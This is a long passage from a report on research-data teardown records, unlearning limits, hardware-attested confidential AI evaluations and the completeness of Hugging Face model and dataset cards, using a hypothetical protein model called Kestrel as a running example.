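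Physical destruction leaves the most persuasive evidence, because an auditor can look at the remains. But the draft advises against shredding or pulverising storage devices for anything except the least sensitive data, because even a small fragment of a modern disk can hold a lot of data. Incinerating or melting the devices is safer.

Chandramouli and Hibbard distinguish verification, which checks whether the erasure technique ran to completion, from validation, which checks whether it was good enough for the data in question. A certificate can easily blur the two. For example, a degausser, which wipes magnetic disks with a strong field, can run perfectly on a flash drive and leave the data in place. A certificate reporting a successful run would then be accurate, but it would not show that the data had been erased.

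The certificate records the device's maker, model and serial number, the method and tool, and the people who checked the result. It has no field for the dataset. Aldane Enzymes could learn from it what happened to a disk, but would need another document to connect that disk with its measurements.

### Shared disks and cloud backups

Kestrel's files always shared disks with other data, so the operator could not sanitise whole disks when the project ended. In their draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard discuss a similar case, in which one customer leaves a data-centre drive that holds several customers' data. The operator can sanitise just that customer's part, but the drive may have moved some of the data elsewhere after a fault, and built-in wiping commands normally work only on the whole device. They prefer sanitising the whole device where possible and consider partial sanitisation better than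 none.

If the operator encrypts each project's files with a separate key, destroying the key for bp217, Kestrel's project, makes those files unreadable on every shared disk at once. The backups also become unreadable if the backup system copied the files in encrypted form. Any copy that a researcher decrypted and saved elsewhere can still be read.

A cloud customer has no access to the disks, so cryptographic erase may be the only workable method. The draft tells organisations to find out their options before they upload anything sensitive. If the provider holds the encryption key, the customer receives a message that the key is gone and has to trust that no backup exists. If the university group holds the key, the group can destroy it, but Aldane then has to trust the group.

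Destroying an encryption key replaces the problem of proving that no copy of the data remains with the smaller problem of proving that no copy of the key remains. A 32-byte key is very easy to copy, but an operator can generate it inside a device designed never to release it, which would be impractical for several terabytes of research data.

### What the model keeps

Even if the Aldane measurements are gone from every disk, Kestrel's weights still reflect them, because the group held back only some of the measurements for testing and trained on the rest. Deleting the measurements does not change the weights. For example, suppose a toy model reads three melting temperatures, 60, 62 and 70 °C, and stores only their average, 64 °C. Deleting the temperature file leaves that average in the model.

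In this case it is possible to take the third temperature out again: (3 × 64 − 70) / 2 = 61. The calculation needs the deleted value, and it works because each temperature contributes to the average separately. Training a neural network is different. At each step the software adjusts the weights, w, slightly:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η gₜ(wₜ)

Here gₜ is the direction in which the error on the current batch of examples grows fastest, and η sets the size of the step. Each adjustment depends on the weights at that moment, so an Aldane measurement used early in training affects every later step, including those that use only public sequences. Nobody can simply subtract its effect at the end.

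The dependable remedy is to retrain the model without the measurements. For Kestrel this could take another 8,064 GPU hours, or less if the group had saved a version from before the model was trained on them. "Unlearning" methods need less compute because they adjust the finished weights instead. To check whether they worked, a tester typically looks for traces of the data in the model, but may find none because the test was too weak. A membership inference test, the kind that output checkers use on models leaving a TRE, has the same limitation and also needs the original records. If the group had already deleted the measurements, it would have to borrow them from Aldane again to run the test.

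Data can influence a model without leaving a recoverable copy in it. Kestrel may have learned only a general pattern about heat resistance, and Aldane might not mind that. A contractual duty to delete "the measurements" probably covers only the files, while a duty to delete everything derived from them could extend to the weights. In either case, Aldane cannot judge its position unless the teardown record names the models trained on its data.

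### Copies that nobody knows about

Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that if an organisation loses track of its storage devices, its sanitisation records show what happened to particular devices but not whether it sanitised every device it should have. Similarly, with good evidence, a teardown record can establish that someone destroyed every copy of a file that the project knows about. Aldane wants to know that no copies remain, but there may always be some that the project doesn't know about, since a few megabytes of measurements would fit on a phone or in an email attachment.

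It is much easier to prove that a laboratory has a file than to prove that it doesn't. If Aldane suspects that the second laboratory has the file, it can send the laboratory a new random number. A laboratory that wants to prove it has the file can reply with the hash of the number and the file joined together. No equivalent test can show that a laboratory lacks the file, because one that has it can decline to answer.

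Keeping the data in one place from the start is the nearest thing to a proof of absence. If the measurements never leave a closed environment, and the environment logs every export, an auditor has a limited number of places to search. A TRE comes much closer to this than the shared cluster did, but, as SATRE acknowledges, a user may still photograph the screen. At 50 measurements to a screen, copying the Aldane data would take 248 photographs, which is tedious but possible. Kestrel's 12 GB of weights would be far too large to steal this way.

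A signed statement, like the one UK Biobank relies on, still helps because it gives a named person a reason to look properly. But it should describe the search as well as the conclusion. The entry "none known" on Kestrel's record protects its signatories even if a copy turns up later. If the entry instead said that R. Osei asked all four account holders, and that each checked their laptop and email, an investigator could follow it up and see where nobody had looked.

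### Auditing a sample

A facility that closes hundreds of projects cannot investigate every one, but it can audit some at random. If a share p of its certificates is false and an auditor examines n of them, the chance of finding at least one false certificate is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 5% false and 20 audits, this is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Reaching 95% takes 59 audits.

| Share of certificates that are false | Chance that 20 audits find at least one | Audits needed for a 95% chance |
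|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 299 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 10% | 88% | 29 |
| 20% | 99% | 14 |

The formula assumes a large pool of certificates. If a facility has only 100 and five are false, 20 audits have a 68% chance of finding at least one, and 45 audits are enough for a 95% chance. If 20 audits from a large pool find no false certificates, that result is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a false rate of nearly 14%.

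The calculation also assumes that an auditor recognises every false certificate. If auditors recognise only half of them, the chance of catching at least one in 20 audits falls from 64% to 40%, and a 95% chance takes 119 audits instead of 59. For a copy on a home laptop, the catch rate is close to zero, and no realistic number of audits can compensate. Sampling is a good way to check how carefully people handle the copies an auditor can reach, but it cannot find the others, and it is little help with a particular closure that the auditor didn't pick. A facility would do better to audit all its most sensitive projects and sample the rest.

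Commercial auditors already sample deletions. In audits under SOC 2, a widely used framework for auditing how companies protect customers' data, they may request the tickets for a sample of deletions, according to Morsella's *ER-71 Customer Data Deletion Tickets for a Sample of Customer Data Deletions*. They compare the tickets with the company's own commitments, which may be to delete data when a customer leaves or only when a customer asks. A ticket is evidence that staff handled the request, but someone has to check the storage to find out whether the data are gone.

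An auditor of Kestrel's closure would try to open the file in each listed location, search the backup catalogue after 30 May, and compare the surviving copies listed on the record with the cluster's transfer log. That comparison takes a few minutes and would have revealed the external address.

### Keeping evidence for an investigation

A group that has misused a project has good reason to delete quickly and thoroughly, which from outside looks just like a conscientious closure. Deletion can also destroy evidence by accident. Chandramouli and Hibbard strongly advise organisations to consult their records and privacy officers before sanitising anything, so that staff do not destroy material the law requires them to keep.

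Much of the conflict goes away if the operator treats the data and the records about the data separately. Under SATRE's guidance on closing projects, the operator archives the logs even if it deletes the datasets. Kestrel's operator could likewise delete the Aldane measurements but keep the log of who opened them and a hash of each deleted file. If the second laboratory's file had the same hash as Kestrel 1.0, investigators would know that the two files were identical. A different hash would prove very little, because storing each parameter in two bytes instead of four halves the file's size and changes the hash, but the model works almost as before.

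Deletion can destroy evidence, because nobody can test what a deleted model would have done with viral proteins, or search a deleted dataset for viral sequences that the screening missed. For projects with a serious dual-use risk, the operator could give an encrypted copy to an independent custodian for a fixed period. The operator and the data owner would each hold half of the key, so neither could open the copy alone. Either could complete the deletion at the end of the period by destroying their half, but they could also do this early to get rid of the evidence.

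Data owners can fairly object that any such arrangement creates one more copy for someone to steal, and Aldane might well refuse. If the data concern people, as the hospital's measurements for Kestrel-V do, data protection law also limits how long anyone may keep them. The parties should therefore agree on retention in the contract before the data arrive, and include a rule that suspends deletion if an investigation begins. Such a rule would not have saved the cluster's copy of Kestrel's weights, because the operator deleted it in April and the second laboratory came to light in October. Investigators would have to use the copy on the group's own server and trust that nobody had changed it.

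### A minimum teardown record

The fields below draw on the Turing, SATRE and NIST documents and on the weaknesses in Kestrel's record. They are a proposal that no standards body has adopted.

| Field | What Kestrel's record would need |
|---|---|
| Project and authority | bp217; R. Osei's request to close it; the contract with Aldane |
| Machines and accounts | Closing date; the four account names and the date each lost access |
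| Inventory | The Aldane measurements, the public sequences, Kestrel 1.0 and every saved version, with a hash for each file |
| Deletion | For each file and location: method, date, result, and who checked it |
| Backups and keys | Expiry on 30 May; who holds any keys; a date in June for checking the catalogue |
| Exports | The 12 GB transfer on 24 March, the account "mlind", the owner of the external address, and who approved it |
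| Surviving copies | The weights on the group's server, the person responsible for them, and a date for reviewing whether to keep them |
| Models trained on deleted data | Kestrel 1.0, and what the contract allows the group to do with it |
| Search for other copies | Whom R. Osei asked, what they checked, and what nobody could check |
| Evidence kept | Logs and hashes, who holds them and until when; any investigation that suspends deletion |
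| Signatures | R. Osei and the duty manager after the deletion, and the duty manager again after the backup check |

The operator and the group already have most of this information at closure, so a small project could complete the record in an hour or two. The export field would probably take longest, because someone has to go through the transfer log and ask about each unfamiliar address. When Kestrel closed, all four account holders were still around to answer.

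## Trials of records backed by hardware

The model card for Kestrel, the hypothetical protein model, reports no test on viral proteins. Suppose a biosecurity institute has 500 questions that could provide one. The institute won't share them, because they amount to a list of dangerous variants and the group that developed Kestrel could train on them. The group won't share the weights, because it has already lost track of one copy. Even if one side agreed to share, readers of the updated card would have to take the two parties' word for the score.

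A trusted execution environment, or enclave, could in principle deal with both problems. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes it as an isolated part of a computer that encrypts data before storing them in memory and decrypts them only for a computation. The chip can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which code it loaded. (RAND also uses the word for paperwork, as American funding rules do for researchers' written declarations. Here it means only the hardware kind.)

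### How attestation works

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain in *Double Blind Evals* that the manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives its private signing key. The manufacturer also publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

When the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control, from the firmware through the operating system to the application. The chip signs these hashes, called the measurement, and sends them in a report to whoever requested it.

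Before sending any data, an outsider checks that the report's signature traces back to the manufacturer. The report must also include a random number that the outsider has just supplied, or the operator could replay an old report from before somebody changed the software. Every hash must also match its expected value. A hash identifies a fixed piece of software without revealing what the software does, so the outsider needs the source code and a build process that produces identical files every time. Anyone can then rebuild the software and compare hashes.

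The report also contains a public key that the enclave created at startup. The outsider uses this key to set up an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. This prevents an operator from showing a genuine report from one machine and collecting the data on another.

Anything outside the measurement is unprotected. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, eight of them severe, in a large enclave system. Its first lesson is never to trust data that the measurement does not cover.

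### A confidential test in order

Tinfoil (2026), a company that promotes such arrangements, calls them "verifiable clean rooms". Under the procedure that Trask and colleagues propose, Kestrel's test would go like this:

1. The group or the institute rents a machine with an enclave. Whoever rents it can switch it off, but gets no other special power.
2. Both parties request the signed report and check it.
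3. If their programs have to fit together closely, each supplies a mock version of its secret, such as a dummy model that accepts the same inputs.
4. The group uploads Kestrel's weights and the code that runs them. The institute uploads its questions and scoring code.
5. Each party reviews the other's code, and nothing runs until both approve.
6. The enclave puts the questions to the model and releases the agreed output to one or both parties.
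7. The enclave shuts down, which destroys the key to its memory.

The review in step 5 is difficult if the code is also secret. Trask and colleagues would let each party black out parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. These functions are elementary operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, that cannot send anything out of the enclave. Software checks the hidden code against the list.

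Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, specify what the signed result should contain. In simplified form:

A = Sign(software measurement, H(model), H(test code and questions), result)

H is a hash function, as in a tamper-evident log. Anyone with a copy of the weights can hash them and check whether they are the ones that got the score. In Schnabl and colleagues' pseudocode for the test itself, the signature covers the two hashes but not the result, although their text includes it. A working system would need to sign the result too, or somebody could publish a different score beside a genuine attestation.

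### The 2024 pilot with a stand-in model

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried an early version with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the trial used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's own models. The test data were five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers, instead of the Institute's secret ones. The enclave combined an Nvidia H100 GPU with an AMD processor on Microsoft's cloud.

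The partners tested whether two organisations could agree on a computation and enforce the agreement, and found that they could. They did not report the financial cost or GPT-2's score, which would have meant little with five questions. Writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Transferring the files, running the test and delivering the results took 71 seconds of that, or about 4%. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) says the run took "under two hours", which is true but makes the computing sound much slower than it was.

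The pilot kept the weights and questions private, but not the design of the model or the Institute's test code. Participants found the process too technical and asked for something like the lock icon browsers show for secure websites. OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the pilot missed the main goal, because neither organisation had a real secret at stake.

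### Signed benchmark scores for Llama

Schnabl and colleagues, four researchers at Cambridge, had no outside partner. They ran Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in an enclave on Amazon's cloud and gave it 500 prompts from each of the public benchmarks MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summaries of news articles) and ToxicChat (attempts to provoke offensive replies). The enclave had no GPU, so they compressed the model to four bits per parameter. They then repeated the tests without an enclave.

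| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed model in the enclave, 4 cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Compressed model, no enclave, 4 cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| Compressed model, no enclave, 8 cores | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% |
| 16-bit model on a GPU, no enclave | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

Running the model in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as running it on a GPU. The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%, but it doubled the cost because it needed a larger rented machine. The lack of a GPU accounts for the rest. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the four-core machine without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves with GPUs to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times.

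The enclave did not noticeably change the scores. With 500 questions, chance alone moves a score near 50% by a couple of points, so the differences among the compressed model's three results could be due to chance. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the larger gap between these results and the GPU's to the compression and a shorter limit on input length. Toxic replies were similarly rare in the enclave (2.4%) and on the GPU (2.6%), but the summaries were somewhat worse in the enclave.

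The gap matters because Schnabl and colleagues propose letting a developer test a compressed model and deploy the full one. An enclave would compress the model and sign a statement linking the two versions. The statement is good evidence that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. Here, their MMLU scores differed by 7.5 percentage points.

Their protocol also covers later use of the model by the public. A second enclave loads the model, compares its hash with that of the tested model, and stops if the hashes differ. Each reply comes with an attestation of the model's identity and score.

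### Gemini on private questions

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first trial with real secrets on both sides. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights Google does not release. The main evaluator was AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for independent audits. Its founder, Miles Brundage, used to lead policy research at OpenAI, and its donors include employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

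AVERI used questions from AILuminate (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that measures how well a system resists prompts designed to elicit dangerous, illegal or undesirable behaviour. The questions came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. The main test ran in Google's cloud on an Intel processor and a single H100 GPU with 80 GB of memory.

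The purpose was to keep the questions out of future training data. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark questions in about half of 31 models. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares the problem to a student seeing an exam paper in advance. It says that contracts and promises not to log prompts have long kept outside tests confidential, and presents the enclave as a stronger safeguard.

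The trial's report contains no scores, so it is evidence about the method, not about Gemini's safety. It also doesn't give the trial's cost. The overhead figure of "less than 5%" comes from a 2023 Nvidia article, not from a measurement during the trial. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers themselves, so an attestation could cover how the model produced the answers, but not the grades.

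Trask and colleagues disclose several compromises. Rewriting Gemini's software to use only open-source components was too much work, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all the code and that the approved list did not cover all of it. Outsiders cannot reproduce the operating system's builds, because these use private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

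The last compromise is the most serious. An enclave is meant to protect its users unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude. Google was both the cloud provider and the developer under test, so the evaluators' protection from Google depended partly on Google itself. Half of the paper's 30 authors work at Google. None of this suggests that anyone leaked the questions, but a sceptical reader would find the trial considerably more convincing if it were repeated on another company's cloud with an independent verifier.

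### A sandbox that stores approvals

Waseem, Hasan and colleagues (2026) built the sandbox described in *Engineering a Governance-Aware AI Sandbox* at Tampere University in Finland. It is a shared website where companies and universities try out AI models, each in its own workspace. They designed it with three industrial partners and DIMECC, a Finnish company that coordinated the project.

The software checks a user's role, organisation and project before it passes on a request. It stores approvals, the context of each experiment and an audit log as lasting records, so that another team can later see who allowed what. The developers tested it by hand, trying actions that users should not be able to perform, and the software refused them. They did not measure its speed or running cost, or benchmark a particular model.

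The sandbox does not use attestation. Its records sit in an ordinary database, which an administrator could presumably edit without detection unless an outsider held a hash of it. The sandbox also only simulates GPU allocation, so an approval for 16 GPUs does not start a job on any. During development, the team found that one version of the software wrote structured audit records while another only printed messages to a screen. An attestation could show a reviewer which version was running.

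The industrial partners cared more about traceability and visible approvals than about advanced AI features. This finding is encouraging for anyone who wants researchers to keep better records, but it comes from a few firms that had already joined a project on the subject.

### Which claims become checkable

Each project would support a different line on Kestrel's card.

| Project | Line on the card | What a reviewer could check |
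|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 pilot | Evaluation data: 2,400 pairs from Aldane Enzymes | The enclave ran only test code that both the group and Aldane had approved |
| Llama trial | Accuracy: 81% overall | A model file with a particular hash got this score on a particular set of pairs |
| Gemini trial | A future line on viral proteins | The test did not reveal the institute's questions to the group, if all the code is open to inspection |
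| Tampere sandbox | Intended use: industrial enzymes, not toxins or viral proteins | Who approved the project for that use and when, if the reviewer trusts the database |

The lines on training data and computing power are missing because none of the projects attested a training run.

### Poor tests, swapped models and trust in the chip maker

Signing a test result does not make the test better. Kestrel's 81% would be just as uninformative about viral proteins if an enclave had signed it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI control, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to make test results informative beyond the settings tested. Secret questions make it harder for outsiders to judge how informative a result is. Outsiders can use the hash to confirm that two models faced the same questions, but they have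 to trust the evaluator that the questions were good.

A developer could also pass the test with one model and deploy another. Beers and Toner list protection against such a swap among the features that OpenMined might add later. Schnabl and colleagues' check on every reply would catch it, but only if the developer serves all its users from enclaves. That would be expensive at 48 times the cost of a GPU, and still fairly expensive at five times. The check would not help with Kestrel once the group gives scientists the weights to run on their own machines. Those scientists could still compare the file's hash with the tested model's, as long as nobody had converted the file to another number format.

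Trust in the chip maker is harder to avoid. If the secrets inside the chips leak, or the manufacturer mishandles its certification keys, the signatures are worthless. Researchers have also broken the protection from outside, for example by sending malicious interrupts or giving a processor false information about where its memory is. Gloria Z's worry that outsiders cannot adequately audit the hardware applies to every enclave in these trials.

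Trask and colleagues reply that the lowest-level closed firmware is the same for every customer, so an operator cannot alter it to target one victim. A user can also refuse to deal with chips that run outdated firmware. These are good answers to concerns about a dishonest cloud operator, but weaker ones for a government that suspects the manufacturer itself, as might happen under the kind of ban on AI research that Scher considers.

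Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' hardware, so that each reader can rely on whichever maker they trust. But every extra enclave holds another copy of the weights and questions, and one compromised chip is enough to leak them. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs, would remove the need to trust a chip maker's signature. However, Schnabl and colleagues describe an existing system for AI models as orders of magnitude slower. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) records that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss these and other ways of producing evidence without full access to a developer's weights.

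### From one GPU to a cluster

The largest model in these trials ran on a single GPU. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would need at least 13 GPUs of the same size just to hold its weights. Trask and colleagues name multi-machine clusters as the next step. The report on the 2024 pilot warns that the timing of messages between GPUs in such clusters could leak information about the model. Nobody in these trials tested for that.

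Training would be even harder, but it could be more useful to a data owner. Aldane could encrypt its 12,400 measurements for an enclave whose approved software trains Kestrel, releases only the weights and shuts down. The keys exist only in the enclave's protected memory, so shutting down destroys them and makes anything left on the operator's disks unreadable, which is known as cryptographic erase. A teardown record could then cite hardware evidence of deletion, at least for the copies inside the enclave. However, Kestrel's training took 16 GPUs and three weeks, and the weights would still reflect the measurements.

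Enclaves might also help with logs that a company will not show to outsiders. A LessWrong post, *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, proposes running an open-source language model inside an enclave to repeatedly check a laboratory's internal practices. The laboratory could keep its records private, and an outside auditor could verify which model read them and with what instructions. Someone would still have to measure how often the model misses problems.

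Computing may not be the main obstacle. Trask and colleagues consider legal agreements and code review the bottleneck. In the 2024 pilot, people needed almost 27 minutes to agree on a test that involved five public questions and no trade secrets. The Kestrel group's model would fit easily on one GPU, but the group would also need a lawyer, somebody able to review the institute's code, and an institute willing to do the same legal work and code review for a small university project.

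## What counts of public model and dataset cards show

Instead of renting an enclave to test a model, most groups write a card, post it next to the weights on a public website and leave readers to judge the card. The usual website is Hugging Face, which hosts nearly three million models as well as datasets. Each model has its own folder, or repository, and the card is a text file inside it. The card's header can list the licence, the training datasets and the parent model in a form that software can read. Anyone can download the cards in bulk, so researchers have been counting what is in them.

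*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined all 74,970 model repositories on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022 and found cards in 32,111 of them, or 43%. Those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. An automated keyword search for the standard sections found a training section in 74.3% of the cards, a limitations section in 17.4% and an evaluation section in 15.4%. Many cards also had a section on uses, but only 8.1% of those sections mentioned misuse or unsuitable uses.

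The 100 most-downloaded models had fuller cards, and 47% included an evaluation section. To test whether a good card attracts users, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, taking about 40 minutes for each. Weekly downloads rose by 29% for the second batch of 16 models, but the first batch of 26 did no better than similar models with unchanged cards, so developers can't count on a detailed card to increase downloads.

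### Prohibited uses and safety tests

Popular models now nearly always have a card. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026 and found cards for 498 (99.6%). They found safety-specific fields for 376 models (75.2%), but an acceptable use policy, which sets out prohibited uses, for only 106 (21.2%).

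The share of models with a usage policy depends on whether policies that the cards and licences don't mention are counted. Alibaba publishes a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, but neither the cards nor the licences refer to it, so Chae and colleagues left it out. Counting it would have raised the share to about 40%. Leaving it out makes sense for a reviewer who has only the card, but a reviewer who finds no policy there should still check the developer's website.

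A bigger problem is that their measure of safety content can count irrelevant words and miss real safety disclosures. They searched the cards for words based on a NIST list of AI risks, and 256 models had at least one word in the category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. That category includes any word beginning with "capabilit", so a card that mentions "multilingual capabilities" would count. "Availability" counts towards information security. The developers of Kestrel, the invented protein model, ruled out toxins and viral proteins on its card and disclosed that they had not tested the model on viral proteins. The search would score this card zero because it contains none of the listed words in any category.

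Grading the text avoids some of these mistakes. For *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) graded 100 Hugging Face cards in December 2025, marking each of 11 topics as detailed, only mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 65% covered safety evaluation and about 60% covered out-of-scope uses, often superficially. Mamirov and colleagues say little about how they chose the cards, except that they wanted a variety of models. Even a random sample of 100 would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

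They also found 947 different section names in these cards and the documents of five leading models, including 97 names for information about usage. A reviewer or a program that searches a card for "prohibited uses" may well miss them if they are listed under "Ethical notes".

The largest of these studies, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), relies entirely on software. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a model's components, such as its datasets, licence and links to related work. In July 2026, the study used an open-source tool from the security organisation OWASP to generate a list for each of the 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The tool also scores each list for completeness, and the average was 54 out of 100. Only 16.74% of the lists included technical limitations, and 9.76% included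 a safety-risk assessment.

Some of the tool's other results are hard to believe. For example, it found no intended use for any of the 97,940 models, although earlier studies had found many cards with sections on uses. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction limits may affect which fields appear. Filled fields can also be misleading, since nearly every list had a description but only 211 (0.22%) had one that was more than a placeholder.

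The three studies found safety information for 75%, 65% and 10% of models, but they used different samples and different criteria for what counted as safety information. None of these figures is an estimate of how many models have been tested for dangerous capabilities. A card could count in all three studies just for warning that the model "may produce harmful content", even if no test supported the warning. The useful details for dual-use review are what the developers tried to make the model do, how often it complied, and which version they tested.

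### Blank templates

In *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026) found that 753,881 of the 2,305,649 models on Hugging Face on 22 December 2025, about a third, had no card. Fourteen of the files they downloaded were model weights uploaded under the card's file name.

The list of the most common words in the other 1.6 million files begins with "information" and "needed", probably because Hugging Face's template puts "More Information Needed" in each field until somebody replaces it. A card left unfilled still has every recommended heading, so it could do well in a study that counts headings.

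Bajcsy and Keyrouz mainly wanted to compare the cards with NIST's September 2025 outline, the forerunner of its current draft standard. In one test, a card passed if a single heading overlapped sufficiently with a heading in the outline. Against the model template, 54% of the cards for 39 very popular models passed, compared with 35% of those for 92 more ordinary models. With samples this small, the real gap could be anything from almost nothing to nearly 40 percentage points. One matching heading is also a very low standard, as they acknowledge.

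Twenty-eight words from the outline supposedly never occur in any of the 1.6 million cards. They include "available", "number" and "base", so the result probably reflects a processing fault and is weak evidence of how people write cards.

### Where the data came from

A dual-use reviewer would want to trace a model's training data, but most model cards do not name a dataset in their headers. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked the headers of all 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face on 8 August 2025 and found that only 7.1% named a training dataset. Some developers may have described their data in the text of the card instead, which this check would have missed.

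A dataset's name isn't always enough to find it either. Jewitt and colleagues found 12,514 different datasets named in the headers of the part of the collection they followed further, but could match only 10,193 of them to a dataset on the site. The other 19% may be private, deleted, misspelt or hosted elsewhere.

If the name leads to a dataset, the reviewer can turn to the dataset's own card. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, 2024) analysed all 7,433 dataset cards then on Hugging Face. Among the 100 most-downloaded datasets, 86.0% of the cards had something in every section the site suggests, compared with 7.9% for datasets with no downloads. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) coded 321 dataset cards section by section. About two-thirds described the dataset and its structure, but only 18% documented who produced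 the source data, and only 9% had anything under considerations for use. These studies are nearly three years old, and more recent counts have focused on models.

Kestrel-Seqs, the invented dataset behind Kestrel, would have been rated well documented in either study, because its card gives the sources, the collection date and the number of labelled viral sequences the group says it removed. But neither study could have checked whether the group removed them.

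Researchers have caught some false entries by comparing different parts of a dataset's documentation. The audit *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) found two resources whose descriptions implied native authorship although their methods sections contradicted it. The auditors could notice this only because the creators had published their methods. A two-line dataset card would not contain enough detail for this kind of check.

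Licences have a similar problem. Jewitt and colleagues examined 1,015 datasets that were labelled with one of three common permissive licences and had contributed to models used in public software. Those licences require anyone who passes on the material to include the full licence text and the copyright notice. Only 36 datasets included the text, and only 23 of those also named a rights holder. Large organisations did no better. Of 462 datasets and models from 15 prominent organisations, 7 had both. The search could have missed a few licence files in unusual places, but not enough to change the overall result.

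For a security reviewer, the missing copyright notice probably matters more than the missing licence text, because a notice would identify someone to ask about the data. The licence label might also be wrong. Jewitt and colleagues cite earlier audits by the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group, which found that permissive labels could conflict with the terms of the underlying sources.

### What derived models leave out

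Many models on Hugging Face are modified versions of other models. A developer may fine-tune a model on new data, compress it to run on cheaper machines, add a small set of weights or merge it with another model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used header fields to build family trees from 1.86 million models. One IBM language model had 146 descendants over five generations.

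In these trees, where both parent and child had a card, the child's was about half as long on average. About 30% of derived models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". A short card can be adequate for a compressed copy if it links to the parent's card and the developer has changed nothing else. It is much less adequate for a fine-tuned model, because the parent's test results may no longer apply. For example, a word-for-word copy of a card for the original Evo 2 would mislead users of the version that researchers later fine-tuned on viral sequences.

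Restrictions on use also disappear between parent and child models. Laufer and colleagues compared licences across 320,065 parent-child pairs and found that the licence had changed in 15% of them. Most changes were towards more permissive terms. Google's Gemma licence, for instance, prohibits certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include the agreement. When a child of a Gemma model had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains such restrictions. A person who downloads the child may never learn that the parent's developer prohibited certain uses.

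Credit for the original work is rarely passed on either. Jewitt and colleagues took the few datasets and models that had complete licence documents and checked whether the models and applications built on them kept the same copyright notices. Only 16 of 58 links from a dataset to a model (28%) preserved the notice, though with so few links the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 40%. The estimate for links from a model to an application is more precise, at 121 of 2,104, or 6%.

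The reviewer can do all this only if they know which model is the parent. In Jewitt and colleagues' count, 29.6% of all models had a named parent. Lu, Qian and Jin (2026), in *Visible but Not Yet Curatable*, searched for compact and derived models by size, format and model family. Of the 191,375 repositories they had collected by May 2026, 53.5% had a field naming an upstream model. Some of the rest were original models with no parent, so the rate among derived models must be higher.

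Even fairly small gaps in the naming of parent models add up over several generations. If 80% of derived models name their parent, and the omissions are independent of one another, the chance of following three links back to the original is 0.8³, or about 51%. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that chains of two or more links account for 7% of model downloads. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which only 27.9% of those who publish models and 31.4% of those who reuse them traced a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent.

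A familiar name in the title can't replace a parent field, because "Llama" might refer to the model that the developer fine-tuned, one whose answers served as training data, or one used only for comparison. An expert working with Lu and colleagues checked 200 records of research papers about such models. Of these records, 79% had enough evidence to assign the model to a family, but only 28% clearly identified one main family as its source.

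All 97,940 component lists had a version, so the version field can't distinguish careful developers from careless ones. It also doesn't show whether anybody updated the card when the weights changed. If the Kestrel group replaced its weights with an improved set and didn't update the card, the card would still give the old model's accuracy of 81%.

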